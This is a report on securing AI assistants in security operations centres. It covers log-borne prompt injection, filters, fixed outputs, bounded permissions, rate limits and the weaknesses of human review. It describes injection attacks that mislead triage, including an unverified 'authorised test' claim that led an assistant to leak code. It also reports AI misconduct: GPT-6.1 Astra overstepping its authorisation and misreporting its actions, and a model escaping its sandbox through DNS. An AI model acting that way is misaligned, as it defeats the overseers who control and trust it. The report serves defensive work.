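A filter can delete or mask suspicious text before the model sees it. In the table, keyword removal cut the success rate of imitated layout in summaries from 75% to 27%. Filters are good at catching excessive length and familiar phrases but miss much of the rest. When Gazani and colleagues put injected text into 20 alerts, their pattern filter caught 3. A second check, which used the model Gemma 3 12B to look for instructions, caught 18. Every alert contained injected text, so the test did not measure how many ordinary alerts the check would block. Shah found that Google's commercial filter caught none of 32 injected texts inside logs and Microsoft's caught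 one, although both filters recognised the same texts when they were presented alone.

Removing suspicious text can also destroy evidence. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares found that doing so, with no other protection, made triage worse for all four models. Claude's failure rate rose from 53% to 73%. They attribute this to lost context, since a strange command may be both the injected text and the best sign of an intrusion. The damage was clearest when the models had to list indicators of compromise, which are the addresses, domains and files that identify an attack. With a broad filter, the models recovered only 51% to 75% of these indicators, whereas three of the four recovered at least 97% without any filter.

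*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a more favourable result, in which cleaning that took account of the data's structure blocked attacks on IT-operations agents without harming their normal work. Those agents diagnose faults, so they probably depend less on strings written by outsiders than security agents do.

A SOC can avoid most of the evidence loss from filtering by cleaning only the model's copy and keeping the original for analysts. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares extract possible indicators before filtering. Gazani and colleagues mask the injected text, keep details such as the source address, and raise a new alert about the attempt. Few legitimate users have reason to write instructions to a SOC's model, so a filter that silently deletes such instructions discards a strong sign of an attack.

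#### Restricting outputs to fixed forms

With fixed outputs, the software accepts only answers from a list, such as one of three labels or a prewritten sentence. The model then can't copy an attacker's words into a report or request an action that isn't on the list. But injected text can still affect how the model reads the log, and the attacker may want one of the allowed answers. In the table, false authority changed 33% of labels with fixed outputs and 15% with marking alone.

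The list can also permit harmful answers. Gazani and colleagues' approved actions include deleting a file, so a model can choose the wrong file and still give a valid answer. Fixed forms also lose detail, including doubts and unexpected findings. The list should at least include "not enough evidence", so the model doesn't have to choose between harmless and malicious.

#### Separating the reader from the actor

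In a design called CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request without seeing untrusted data, and a second model reads the data but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks what each piece of data may be used for, as wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* explains. Text in a log can therefore mislead the second model without directly causing an action. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* calls such designs promising but reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted them by August 2026. It favours limits outside the model, partly because human testers got past all 12 defences examined in one study.

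The reader can still return a false answer, and a plan that relies on that answer will go wrong. *ARGUS* (2026) makes the related criticism that isolation usually doesn't establish whether a particular action follows from the user's task and genuine evidence.

This design also suits investigation badly, because the next search usually depends on what the last one found, and a planner that never receives the evidence can't follow an unexpected lead. A compromise is to pass the planner only values in a fixed format, such as an address, a time or a file's fingerprint. This would leave out the wording of a command or an email, which sometimes reveals the attack, so an analyst needs a way to open the original.

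#### Checking claims with ordinary code

Code can check that a cited record exists, that it contains the value in the report, and that it concerns the right machine, account and time. These checks stop invented findings, including any caused by injected text. Manivannan and Alharthi require every name, time and count in a report to match a collected record. They found no unsupported claims in ten test scenarios, though they scored the reports themselves.

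Such a check would not have caught the attacks that Canale's models wrongly closed, because every event the models cited was in the evidence. The models drew the wrong conclusions from those events. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds that an answer can match its sources and still be wrong if the sources are false, and that several sources can agree on the same error.

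People should write the checking code in advance. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a tool in which a model writes the code that searches logs, and warns that injected text could lead the model to write plausible code that returns wrong results. Code can't check an interpretation, such as a claim that the logins look automated. The system should label such sentences as interpretation rather than delete them, because deleting every unchecked sentence would lose useful reasoning.

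### Evidence without authority

None of these defences reliably stops a convincing false statement. The safer principle is that the assistant never treats anything it finds in evidence as permission to act or as a reason to lower the standard for dismissal. It can search further or escalate because of a log entry, but dismissal requires stronger evidence.

Ordinary software has to enforce the principle, because a model that has only been told to follow it can be persuaded not to. In Canale's final design, software scores each alert's risk and sends the most serious ones to analysts whatever the model concludes. In three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts this way. An attacker who adapted cover stories over four rounds targeted seven of the other 25. Gemini 4 twice closed the targeted alert, but other alerts from the same intrusions stayed open, so none of the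 seven attacks was hidden. In three new runs without that attacker, the model still missed four attacks.

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares used fixed rules to set the severity when the evidence contained certain signs of compromise. The rules alone cut triage failures to between 8% and 17%. They wrote the rules by hand for the kinds of scenario in their test, so the gain is likely to be smaller on unfamiliar attacks. Limiting what the assistant can do adds a safeguard in case the model is still misled.

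### When the log entry is true

The principle is hardest to defend when the evidence is true. Suppose an IT administrator did approve the finance laptop's 02:00 transfer, and the job description in the transfer's record includes that approval and a change number. A thief could have typed the same words, and the assistant can't tell the difference by reading them. It should therefore still refuse to accept the description, even though refusing looks like a waste of time.

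Models handle unverified claims of permission badly. In a test that Help Net Security describes, Mandiant's staff told a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. The assistant then copied confidential code to an account the staff controlled. Campbell and colleagues found that models made the opposite error, refusing students more often when the students said they had permission. An unverified claim should have had no effect in either case.

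The assistant should look up the change number in the company's own change register. If the register contains the approval, the assistant should check that it covers this laptop, account, server, night and amount of data. If it does, the assistant can cite the register in support of dismissing the alert. If the assistant finds no matching record, or can't reach the register, it should escalate the alert and report that the claimed approval is unconfirmed. An analyst can then call the administrator, using a phone number from the staff directory rather than the log.

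An entry in the register is authoritative only if the suspect could not have written it. An intruder with an administrator's account might approve their own change, so the check should include who requested the change, who approved it and when. In one of the simulated attacks in Canale's study, approvals from several people arrived within seconds.

This rule will send some harmless alerts to analysts, especially where administrators approve changes by chat or in conversation. The team can reduce the number of these alerts by recording approvals. If the team relaxed the rule instead, anyone who can write to a log could help close an alert about their own activity.

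## Limiting what the assistant can do

Suppose the assistant concludes that the finance laptop's 02:00 transfer is theft and that the laptop should come off the network. What it can do next depends on the account and tools the team has given it. Bounded action is action within limits enforced by software outside the model. For example, the tool that isolates computers may run under an account with permission to isolate employees' laptops but not servers. If the model calls the tool to isolate a server, the call fails, however convincing the model's reasoning is.

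Bounded action limits the assistant's permissions, so it still works when the model is wrong and the analyst believes it. It doesn't improve the assistant's judgement, and an assistant with permission to isolate laptops can still isolate the wrong one. An instruction such as "never isolate a server" is weaker, because it is only text in the model's input and the model may not follow it. Developers may also train a model to ask before doing anything drastic, but the team can't inspect or adjust that behaviour. Human approval adds a person who can refuse a bad request, though a persuasive report may lead that person to approve it. A team can combine all of these safeguards with bounded action.

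### Why the limit has to be outside the model

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares attacks on language models with an older attack on databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can stop the database attack by making the database always treat a visitor's text as data, but they cannot make a language model do this. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without its privileges can trick it into using them on their behalf. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could do whatever the assistant's tools allow, and to limit those tools with ordinary software.

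He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A SOC's assistant reads web requests from strangers, so under this rule it could never isolate anything. That is too strict for a team that wants to contain a theft at night, but it is a sensible default while the assistant investigates. A team that relaxes the rule relies on the checks between the model's request and the action.

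Limits are also necessary when nobody has deceived the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national agencies, describes an imaginary assistant that installs software updates and can write to any file. An insider with no authority over the firewall logs asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The assistant does both because its permissions allow it, and a more obedient model would make the same mistake.

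#### The GPT-6.1 Astra tests

A new version of a model can be worse than the last at staying within its limits. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation.

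Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* also reports one improvement in the model, which was less likely to stop before finishing a task. It adds that OpenAI finds it hard to balance this persistence against staying in scope. A SOC wants an assistant that keeps investigating when a search returns nothing, but the same persistence could lead it to look for a way around a refused permission.

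OpenAI ran these tests itself on an unreleased model, and the press reports give no failure rates, so it's unclear how often a SOC would have encountered the problem. The tests still show that a team can't assume a newer model will be as restrained as the one it replaces. Permissions set outside the model stay the same when the team changes models.

Outside limits can fail too. In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot through a gap it found in the handling of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports the NCSC's warning that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. A team should therefore not rely on a single check. For example, the account behind the software that examines isolation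 requests should have no permission over servers, in case the software has a fault.

### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For a SOC, this means considering how the team would undo an action, how many people and systems it affects, and what harm it does if the suspicious activity turns out to be innocent.

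| Action | How to undo it | What it affects | Harm if the activity was innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Nothing to undo | Nothing, unless a heavy search slows the SIEM | Wasted computing time |
| Add a note to a ticket | Correct the note | Anyone who reads the ticket later | A colleague may believe a wrong note |
| Block an outside address | Remove the block, usually within minutes | Everyone who uses a service at that address | A supplier's website or the company's backups stop working |
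| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it, usually within minutes | One employee | Hours of lost work |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | One person on every system, or every program that runs under the account | The person can't work, or the payroll run fails |
| Delete a file | Restore it from a backup, if one exists | Everyone who needs the file | Lost work and lost evidence |
| Isolate a domain controller, the server that handles logins | Reconnect it, if staff can still log in to do so | Everyone whose login depends on it | Much of the organisation may stop working |

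How disruptive an action is can depend on its target. Blocking an IP address at a large hosting company can affect more people than isolating a laptop, because many websites may share that address. Disabling an account in a person's name may also stop an overnight job that nobody remembers setting up. The classification therefore has to cover both the action and its target.

Limits on an assistant should depend more on the type of action than on the assistant's accuracy. Suppose an assistant wrongly isolates ten laptops a month, and each mistake stops one employee from working for an hour. If it wrongly isolates a domain controller and 5,000 people can't log in for an hour, that single mistake does as much harm as about 42 years of laptop mistakes. To do no more harm with domain controllers than with laptops, the assistant could make that mistake only once in that time, and no test of practical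 length could confirm such a low rate. Large organisations usually run several domain controllers so that one can fail, but an assistant that misreads normal activity on one may misread it on the others.

ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework that the NCSC published in September 2026 for estimating how risky a defensive action is. The lowest-risk actions often just advise a person and don't change any system. Dave Chismon of the NCSC said that researchers still need ways to prove that a supposedly low-risk action really is low-risk. For example, before blocking a connection route that appears unused, a team would need to show from its traffic logs that it knows every route its customers use.

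#### Why "reversible" can mislead

An analyst can cancel an isolation with one click, so products and policies tend to class it as reversible. The click restores the connection but not whatever happened while the machine was offline. Let n be the time until someone notices the mistake, u the time it takes to undo it and h the time until serious harm begins. Undoing the action prevents the harm only if

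n + u < h.

If the assistant isolates the finance laptop at 02:15 and a colleague reconnects it at 08:30, an employee who starts work at 09:00 loses nothing. In a hospital, the same action might cut off a computer that shows nurses several patients' heart readings. Serious harm could begin within a minute, before anyone has traced the blank screen to the SOC. In a factory, the isolated machine might control a furnace's cooling. The hospital and factory computers may both run ordinary Windows and look like office machines in the EDR system, so the device register needs to record what each machine does as well as who owns it.

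#### The CrowdStrike outage

The clearest precedent for security software causing widespread damage is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which involved no AI and no attacker. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, distributed a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs with deep access to Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

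CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis traced the crashes to a rule in the update that tried to read a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20, so it read memory outside the permitted area. CrowdStrike's validation software had approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. The company then sent out the update without first testing it on a small group of customers.

CrowdStrike could easily withdraw the update, and did so after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many of them could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. In the inequality, h was a few seconds, and u was days for some organisations.

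An assistant that can only call an isolation tool could not crash computers in this way, but it could still act on one wrong judgement and isolate thousands of machines before anyone intervened, using permissions the organisation had granted. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for this kind of update. Limiting how many machines an assistant can isolate per hour similarly restricts how far a mistake can spread.

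### One isolation request, step by step

The finance laptop's case can show how a set of limits works together. The times and figures in this example are illustrative.

#### While the assistant investigates

The assistant works under its own account. If it used an analyst's account, it would have all her permissions and the logs would record its actions as hers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent with wide access to a company's payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it, and the audit logs look normal because the approvals came from a trusted account.

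The assistant's account is read-only by default, so until 02:11 it can search the SIEM and the device register but cannot change anything. A read-only account can still leak data, because looking up a web address with an outside reputation service sends the address to that service. The NCSC advises denying network connections by default and allowing only those the task requires.

#### When it asks to isolate the laptop

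At 02:11 the model requests isolation through a tool that accepts only a device number, a case number, a duration and a reason. The team chose the model's tools in advance, and none of them lets it write and run its own commands. Ordinary software checks that the device exists, that the register lists it as an employee's laptop, and that at 02:00 it held the address named in the alert. If the assistant had looked up the wrong time and found another machine, the request would fail this last check. The software stores the reason but does not use it in the checks, because an attacker's text may have influenced it.

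The software then checks whether the device is on a list of protected assets, such as domain controllers, medical equipment and the SIEM. This list may not include a newly installed server, so it is safer to list the groups of machines the assistant may isolate and refuse everything else. An intruder who learns which machines the assistant can't isolate will probably target them, so the software should send any refused request to a person immediately.

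The next safeguard is the team's rate limit of three isolations an hour across all copies of the assistant, and this isolation is the first. The limit would hinder the team in a real outbreak of ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment), when it might need to isolate 200 laptops in ten minutes. Reaching the limit should therefore alert someone who can raise it. An attacker might also use up the allowance by setting off false alarms, which is another reason to treat a reached limit as urgent.

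A dry run then works out what the action would do without doing it. It shows that the tool would isolate one laptop, that its owner is not logged in and that one transfer is running. A dry run can only show effects that the software has data on. If the payroll system collects a file from the laptop at 06:00, the dry run will not show that connection unless somebody has recorded it. Chismon wants researchers to close this gap in knowledge.

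Finally, a separate service issues a credential that can isolate only this laptop and expires after five minutes, so someone who steals it gains very little. The service has to make a new decision for each request, because a short lifetime does not help if it approves every request from the model. In another example from the joint guidance, a support agent keeps using permissions it received when it started, and an attacker who has taken over one of its components can change customers' accounts.

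Depending on the team's policy, a person may also have to approve the isolation before the tool runs.

#### After the laptop goes offline

The laptop loses its network connection at 02:13. The isolation expires after a set time so that a forgotten mistake does not leave an employee offline for days. But if the theft was real, expiry reconnects the thief. Whether to let an action expire depends on which failure would do more damage. For the finance laptop, it would be better to call an analyst shortly before the isolation expires and keep it in place if nobody answers. The team might let a temporary block on an outside address lapse, because the address may soon belong to someone else.

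Rollback requires a way to reach the machine and a record of its earlier state. Products such as CrowdStrike's Falcon and Microsoft Defender leave an isolated computer connected to the vendor's service, so an analyst can release it remotely. For a disabled account, the team also needs a record of the groups and permissions it had. Releasing a laptop carries its own risk because it could restore an intruder's access. A cautious team could let the assistant isolate laptops but allow only people to release them.

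Someone has to be able to stop the assistant if it begins isolating one laptop after another. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. Harshil Parikh, a software executive at Checkmarx, says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone must be able to do this "without a meeting". Checkmarx sells security products, but OpenAI's incident on 20 September supports his point. Mint reports that monitoring software flagged the model's behaviour after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

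An assistant that isolated a computer every 20 seconds could isolate 450 in two and a half hours. With a limit of three isolations in any hour, it could isolate nine. The limit protects the organisation while people find the stop switch. Stopping the assistant does not reconnect the isolated computers, so the team also needs a list of what it has already done.

That list should come from logs that the tools write and the assistant cannot change. The GPT-6.1 Astra tests show why a team should not rely on the model's own account. A complete record includes every request, including those the software refused, along with its arguments, the result of every check and any action taken. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an injected text, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. Under the joint guidance, organisations should similarly prioritise reviewing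 incidents in which a control stopped an agent, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

### What agencies recommend and products document

CISA (2026), the American government's civilian cyber security agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK on 1 May. The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. Read strictly, this would rule out most SOC assistants, even those with read-only access, because security logs contain employees' names, movements and sometimes passwords. The guidance also sets out controls for high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

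The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but this control looks weak for security investigations. Agents that see the same incomplete records could all approve a wrong isolation, just as AIDA's separate roles once agreed on a wrong dismissal. A check in ordinary code against the device register adds information that the agents may not have.

The UK's NCSC has given similar advice in its own name. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises the NCSC's earlier advice, which was to give agents the least access they need for the shortest possible time, and not to deploy an agent whose actions the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain. In August, after several incidents with AI agents, the NCSC published interim advice that formal guidance will replace. The interim advice adds that organisations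 should not rely only on the safeguards built into a model, and that outsiders should easily be able to tell whose agent is contacting their systems.

The joint guidance refers readers to a 2020 design for "zero trust" networks by NIST, the American standards institute. In that design, one component decides whether to grant a request and another enforces the decision. NIST was not writing about language models, but the division suits an isolation request well, since the model should do neither job. OWASP, a security non-profit, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. It attributes the risk to tools with unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions, and too much freedom to act without a check. A log-search tool that can also delete logs has an unnecessary function, and removing that function is safer than telling the model not to use it.

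The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, also recommends sandboxes, least privilege and audit logs to organisations that deploy agents. Its members have an interest in leaving this work to their customers, although usually only the customers know which machines matter. The agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they refer to one another's work and the joint guidance does not measure how much damage any control prevents. The case for the controls rests mainly on long experience with ordinary software and on incidents such as the CrowdStrike outage.

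Microsoft's 2025 documentation describes two ways of setting limits. Security Copilot, its assistant for security teams, works with the permissions of the person using it. A junior analyst therefore can't use it to open data she couldn't open herself, but an administrator's session gives it much wider access. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption, which is not a chat assistant, contains devices and accounts by itself when it detects an attack with high confidence. Customers can exclude particular accounts and devices, and for critical machines such as domain controllers, Defender can block certain kinds of traffic instead of cutting the machine off. This narrower action would also be useful for an assistant, because it may stop an intruder while people can still log in. These are Microsoft's descriptions of its own products, so customers should test the exclusions before relying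 on them.

### Limits on what the assistant can read and send

An assistant that changes nothing can still expose a lot of data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents attract attackers because they bring together users' questions, company documents and the keys to other services. The NCSC advises counting every key and open session an agent holds when estimating the damage an intruder could do through it. A team should therefore limit the records an assistant can read as carefully as the machines it can isolate. To investigate the finance laptop, the assistant needs the laptop's connection history and the owner's logins, but not the contents of her email.

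#### Local or cloud models

A cloud model runs on its provider's computers, so every log entry the assistant reads leaves the organisation. A contract can restrict how long the provider keeps the data and whether it may train on them, but the customer has to trust the provider to comply. A team can keep its logs in-house by running a model on its own machines, as the university SOC did with the Companion and Hugging Face did after its intrusion. The team then has to buy and secure the hardware, and it can only use models that are available to download.

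How much capability a team loses by using a local model instead of a cloud model depends on the models. In the ALERT-BENCH tests, one small open model matched GPT-4.1, while another of similar size missed most of the attacks. The best cloud models of 2026 are considerably stronger than GPT-4.1, so a team that compares local models only with GPT-4.1 may underestimate the loss. It can measure the difference by running the local and cloud models on old tickets that contain no confidential data.

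An assistant that runs on a local model can still send data to outside services through its tools. If a tool uploads a suspicious file to a public malware-scanning service, the service's other customers may be able to download it, and it could be a confidential contract. An intruder who watches such services may also learn that the team has found the file. It is usually safer to let the assistant look up the file's fingerprint and to require a person to approve any upload.

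Some teams may prefer to hide names before sending data to a cloud model. The software replaces each name with a label, such as "user 17", and restores the names in the answer. Using the same label throughout lets the model follow an account from one machine to another. But the labels also hide details that could decide the case, such as that user 17 works in payroll, or that a server's name differs from the company's by one letter. The strictest policy is to send no confidential data at all. At eSentire, this left analysts with a chatbot that could explain commands but not investigate an alert.

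#### Keeping customers apart

A firm that monitors many organisations has to prevent one customer's data from appearing in another's investigation. Software should enforce this separation, because the model may not follow an instruction to use only the right customer's records. The software should start each investigation with a credential for a single customer and add that customer's identity to every search, so that the model never supplies it. Saved notes and old tickets need the same separation. A search of past tickets should exclude other customers' tickets before it looks for matches, because the model can repeat anything it has read.

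Keeping customers' data separate makes some attacks harder to detect. If the server that received the finance laptop's transfer also received files stolen from another customer last week, an assistant confined to one customer's data would have no record of it. The firm can share the server's address and the fingerprints of malicious files among its customers while withholding names, documents and the text of tickets. An address can identify a victim if it belongs to that customer's own server, so the firm should check each item before sharing it. The assistant would then have evidence that the server is dangerous, but no information about who the other victim was.

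## What makes human review effective

A person can review the assistant's work before, during or after an action. Many products have an approve button for reviewing actions beforehand, but a click doesn't show that the reviewer checked the action. Whether a review can catch a mistake depends on how much time the reviewer has, what they can see, what they know and what consequences they would face for refusing.

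### Before, during and after the action

When approval is required before action, the assistant's request to isolate the finance laptop waits until a person accepts or refuses it. A good reviewer can prevent a mistaken isolation, but waiting for review delays the response to a real theft. If the assistant sends the request at 02:11 and the on-call analyst answers at 02:40, the thief has had another 29 minutes to copy files.

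Under supervision, the assistant acts at once while a person watches and can stop it. The person has to spot a wrong action among many right ones and undo it before serious harm begins. That may be realistic for a laptop nobody uses before 09:00, but hardly for a hospital computer that displays patients' heart readings. People can also be slow to stop a system when they have the power to, as they were in OpenAI's incident of 20 September.

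In an audit, a person re-examines finished cases. An audit usually comes too late to help with the case itself, but it can reveal a kind of alert that the assistant handles badly. It is often the only review a dismissed alert gets, because the assistant may close alerts without asking permission. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a product that checks emails employees have reported as suspicious. It closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts review only those it judges malicious, so they can correct false alarms but never see the attacks it misses.

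Random audits find few missed attacks because they are rare. If an assistant wrongly closes two attack alerts a day among 50,000, an audit of 500 random alerts a day would find one about every 50 days. At three minutes an alert, that audit would take 25 hours of work a day. Auditors should therefore start with the dismissals most likely to be wrong. The published counts in ALERT-BENCH imply that the five comparison methods were wrong in about 18% of dismissals when they had found no records, and in about 9% of the rest. A small random sample is still worthwhile because it may reveal an unexpected kind of mistake.

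### Four conditions for a real review

To review an AI assistant's request, a person needs time to examine it, evidence independent of the assistant's account, the competence to judge that evidence, and the freedom to refuse. An approval screen doesn't guarantee any of these. For example, at 02:11 a reviewer's screen might show only the sentence "Isolate the finance laptop: probable data theft, 95% confidence" above two buttons, Approve and Reject.

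The reviewer may have no time because forty more requests are waiting. The software can also limit the time, for example by cancelling a request after 60 seconds or treating silence as consent. Research on how time pressure affects reliance on automation is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites one study in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less. Less reliance doesn't solve the problem here, because a reviewer who ignores the assistant for lack of time hasn't reviewed its request.

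The one-sentence request also gives her nothing to check it against. If the assistant looked up the wrong laptop, its summary would read just as well. The summary could also leave out a critical detail. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique et al., 2025) found that incident summaries a model wrote alone often omitted critical details.

An analyst who helps write a summary probably has the incident's records open, but a reviewer who receives only the finished text may have nothing to check it against. The approval screen should therefore link to the original records and let the reviewer run her own search, since the records the assistant collected may not be enough. A person with the incomplete records that misled all of AIDA's model roles might well have made the same mistake.

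Competence is harder to supply. Some practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others said models help junior staff most. If both are right, the people who use the assistant most are the least able to review it. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people with a language model did better at routine security tasks, such as spotting phishing. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against advanced attackers, they sometimes followed wrong suggestions and gave less reliable answers. Competence also depends on the system involved. An analyst who knows Windows laptops thoroughly may not know what stops working if a factory's control computer goes offline.

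Reviewers need to be free to refuse a request, and a Reject button doesn't guarantee that. Refusing may require a written justification while approving takes one click, or a manager may judge analysts by the number of tickets they close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with answers suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The task was very different from security work, but approving and refusing should still take the same number of steps, which is an easy precaution. The assistant also should not be able to reword a refused request and resubmit it until somebody accepts, because then the reviewer can only delay the action.

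### Two hundred requests in a shift

Even a competent reviewer with good evidence may have too many requests to examine. If an assistant makes 200 requests in a shift and each takes 3 minutes,

200 × 3 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours.

One reviewer working eight hours without a break would finish 160 reviews. A second reviewer would solve the problem, but many teams have nobody to spare. In a 2025 SANS survey cited in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts.

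The lone reviewer can leave 40 requests waiting, one of which might stop a theft. She can also cut her review time to 2.4 minutes per request, still without a break, or approve some requests without reading them.

A reviewer's experience will reward approving requests without checking them. Suppose 4 of 200 requests are wrong. Approving everything makes her right 98% of the time and lets her finish early, while checking everything takes two and a half hours of reading for each mistake she finds. Nobody is likely to thank her for checking the 196 correct requests, but people will complain if she delays a containment. The harm from a bad approval may appear weeks later or never come to light. A conscientious reviewer can therefore get into the habit of approving requests without ever deciding to stop checking them.

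An approval rate alone is weak evidence of this habit. A reviewer who approves 98% of these requests may have refused the four that were mistakes, or four others at random. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations*, suggest recording how often analysts override the assistant and why. The reasons are more useful, because a colleague can compare them with the evidence. Their framework is conceptual, and they did not test it. The time spent on each decision is another clue, since someone who clears 200 requests in an hour has spent an average of 18 seconds on each.

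An attacker can make the overload worse. Chowdhury and Tanvir warn that intruders may set off storms of false alarms to exhaust analysts. If the assistant turns each alert into a request for human review, an intruder could hide the request that matters among the false ones.

### What practitioners say about over-reliance

Thurner and colleagues asked their 25 practitioners to rate five risks of using language models. In almost all the interviews, over-reliance received the highest rating, ahead of invented findings, bias, performance that declines over time, and data leaks. Participants feared above all that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and miss an attack. Most blamed people rather than the technology, and the researchers grouped their explanations into seven factors:

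- Lack of expertise: analysts with limited knowledge trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
- Familiarisation: constant use reduces people's ability to check independently.
- Normalisation: as trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically.
- Time pressure: a heavy workload makes the model's answer an attractive shortcut.
- Burnout and fatigue: exhausted analysts have less mental energy for criticism.
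- Presentation bias: a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.
- Identification: analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system.

Familiarisation and normalisation both grow with use, so a team that tests its reviewers only in the first month may miss them. One SOC manager predicted how checks might disappear. People find that a language model works in daily life, so they bring it to their security work, where it also works. Eventually they skip a review because skipping is easier, then they skip another, and the model makes more and more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". A few other participants admitted that they already don't always verify what a model tells them.

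The ratings measure how concerned people are about over-reliance, not how often it happens. The interviewers put the risk on the list, which may have made it more prominent to the people they interviewed. On the other hand, people may overstate to a researcher how carefully they check, so more of them may skip checks than the few who admitted it.

Participants had adopted few of the safeguards they recommended. Besides retrieval, they proposed fine-tuning (training a model further on specialist data), but none had fine-tuned a model. They recommended running models on the organisation's own machines, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOCs. At one company, employees got around safeguards by forwarding data to private email accounts so that they could paste it into ChatGPT. Thurner and colleagues attribute much of this haste to competitive pressure.

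Human review was the main exception. Participants described it as an established practice, and one said that experienced colleagues check a model's output by hand. These teams therefore depend heavily on a safeguard that the SOC manager expects people to skip.

### Why analysts at one university stayed alert

Banstola and colleagues think over-reliance may be less of a concern, because the analysts who used the Companion questioned its reports and corrected some of them. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the university offered unusually good conditions for review.

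The users all had at least six months' experience in the SOC, where student analysts typically stay for one or two years. The researchers told them beforehand to treat the output as support for their own decisions, then stayed on hand to observe and answer questions. Analysts chose whether to use the tool, which had no official approval, and did so at their own risk. The whole group had only 108 tickets to review over about three months, little more than one a day.

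Three months may also be too short for a habit to form. Towards the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts didn't correct the assistant, question it or ask for evidence after starting the investigation. They may have already found their answers in the screenshots, or they may have been checking less carefully over time.

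The published counts imply that analysts lowered the Companion's verdict on 34 tickets, for example from uncertain to benign, and raised it on only two. They kept all 38 of its benign verdicts. All 38 may have been right, but if the Companion called any attack benign, the analysts did too. The study is therefore good evidence that these analysts resisted false alarms, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would have caught a missed attack, the error that the interviewed practitioners feared most.

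### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for flaws in software, summarises research on this bias in people. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. An analyst makes the first kind of error by following the assistant's advice to isolate a laptop that was only running a backup, and the second by overlooking a theft because the assistant raised no concern. A review of studies with clinicians found that wrong advice led to errors of commission, and that the effect varied with how the advice was presented and how much effort it took to check.

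There is less evidence on security analysts themselves. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few empirical studies examine how trust signals, such as confidence scores, affect analysts' decisions, particularly in work such as triage, where one kind of error is far more serious than the other.

The largest experiment in a related field is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent.

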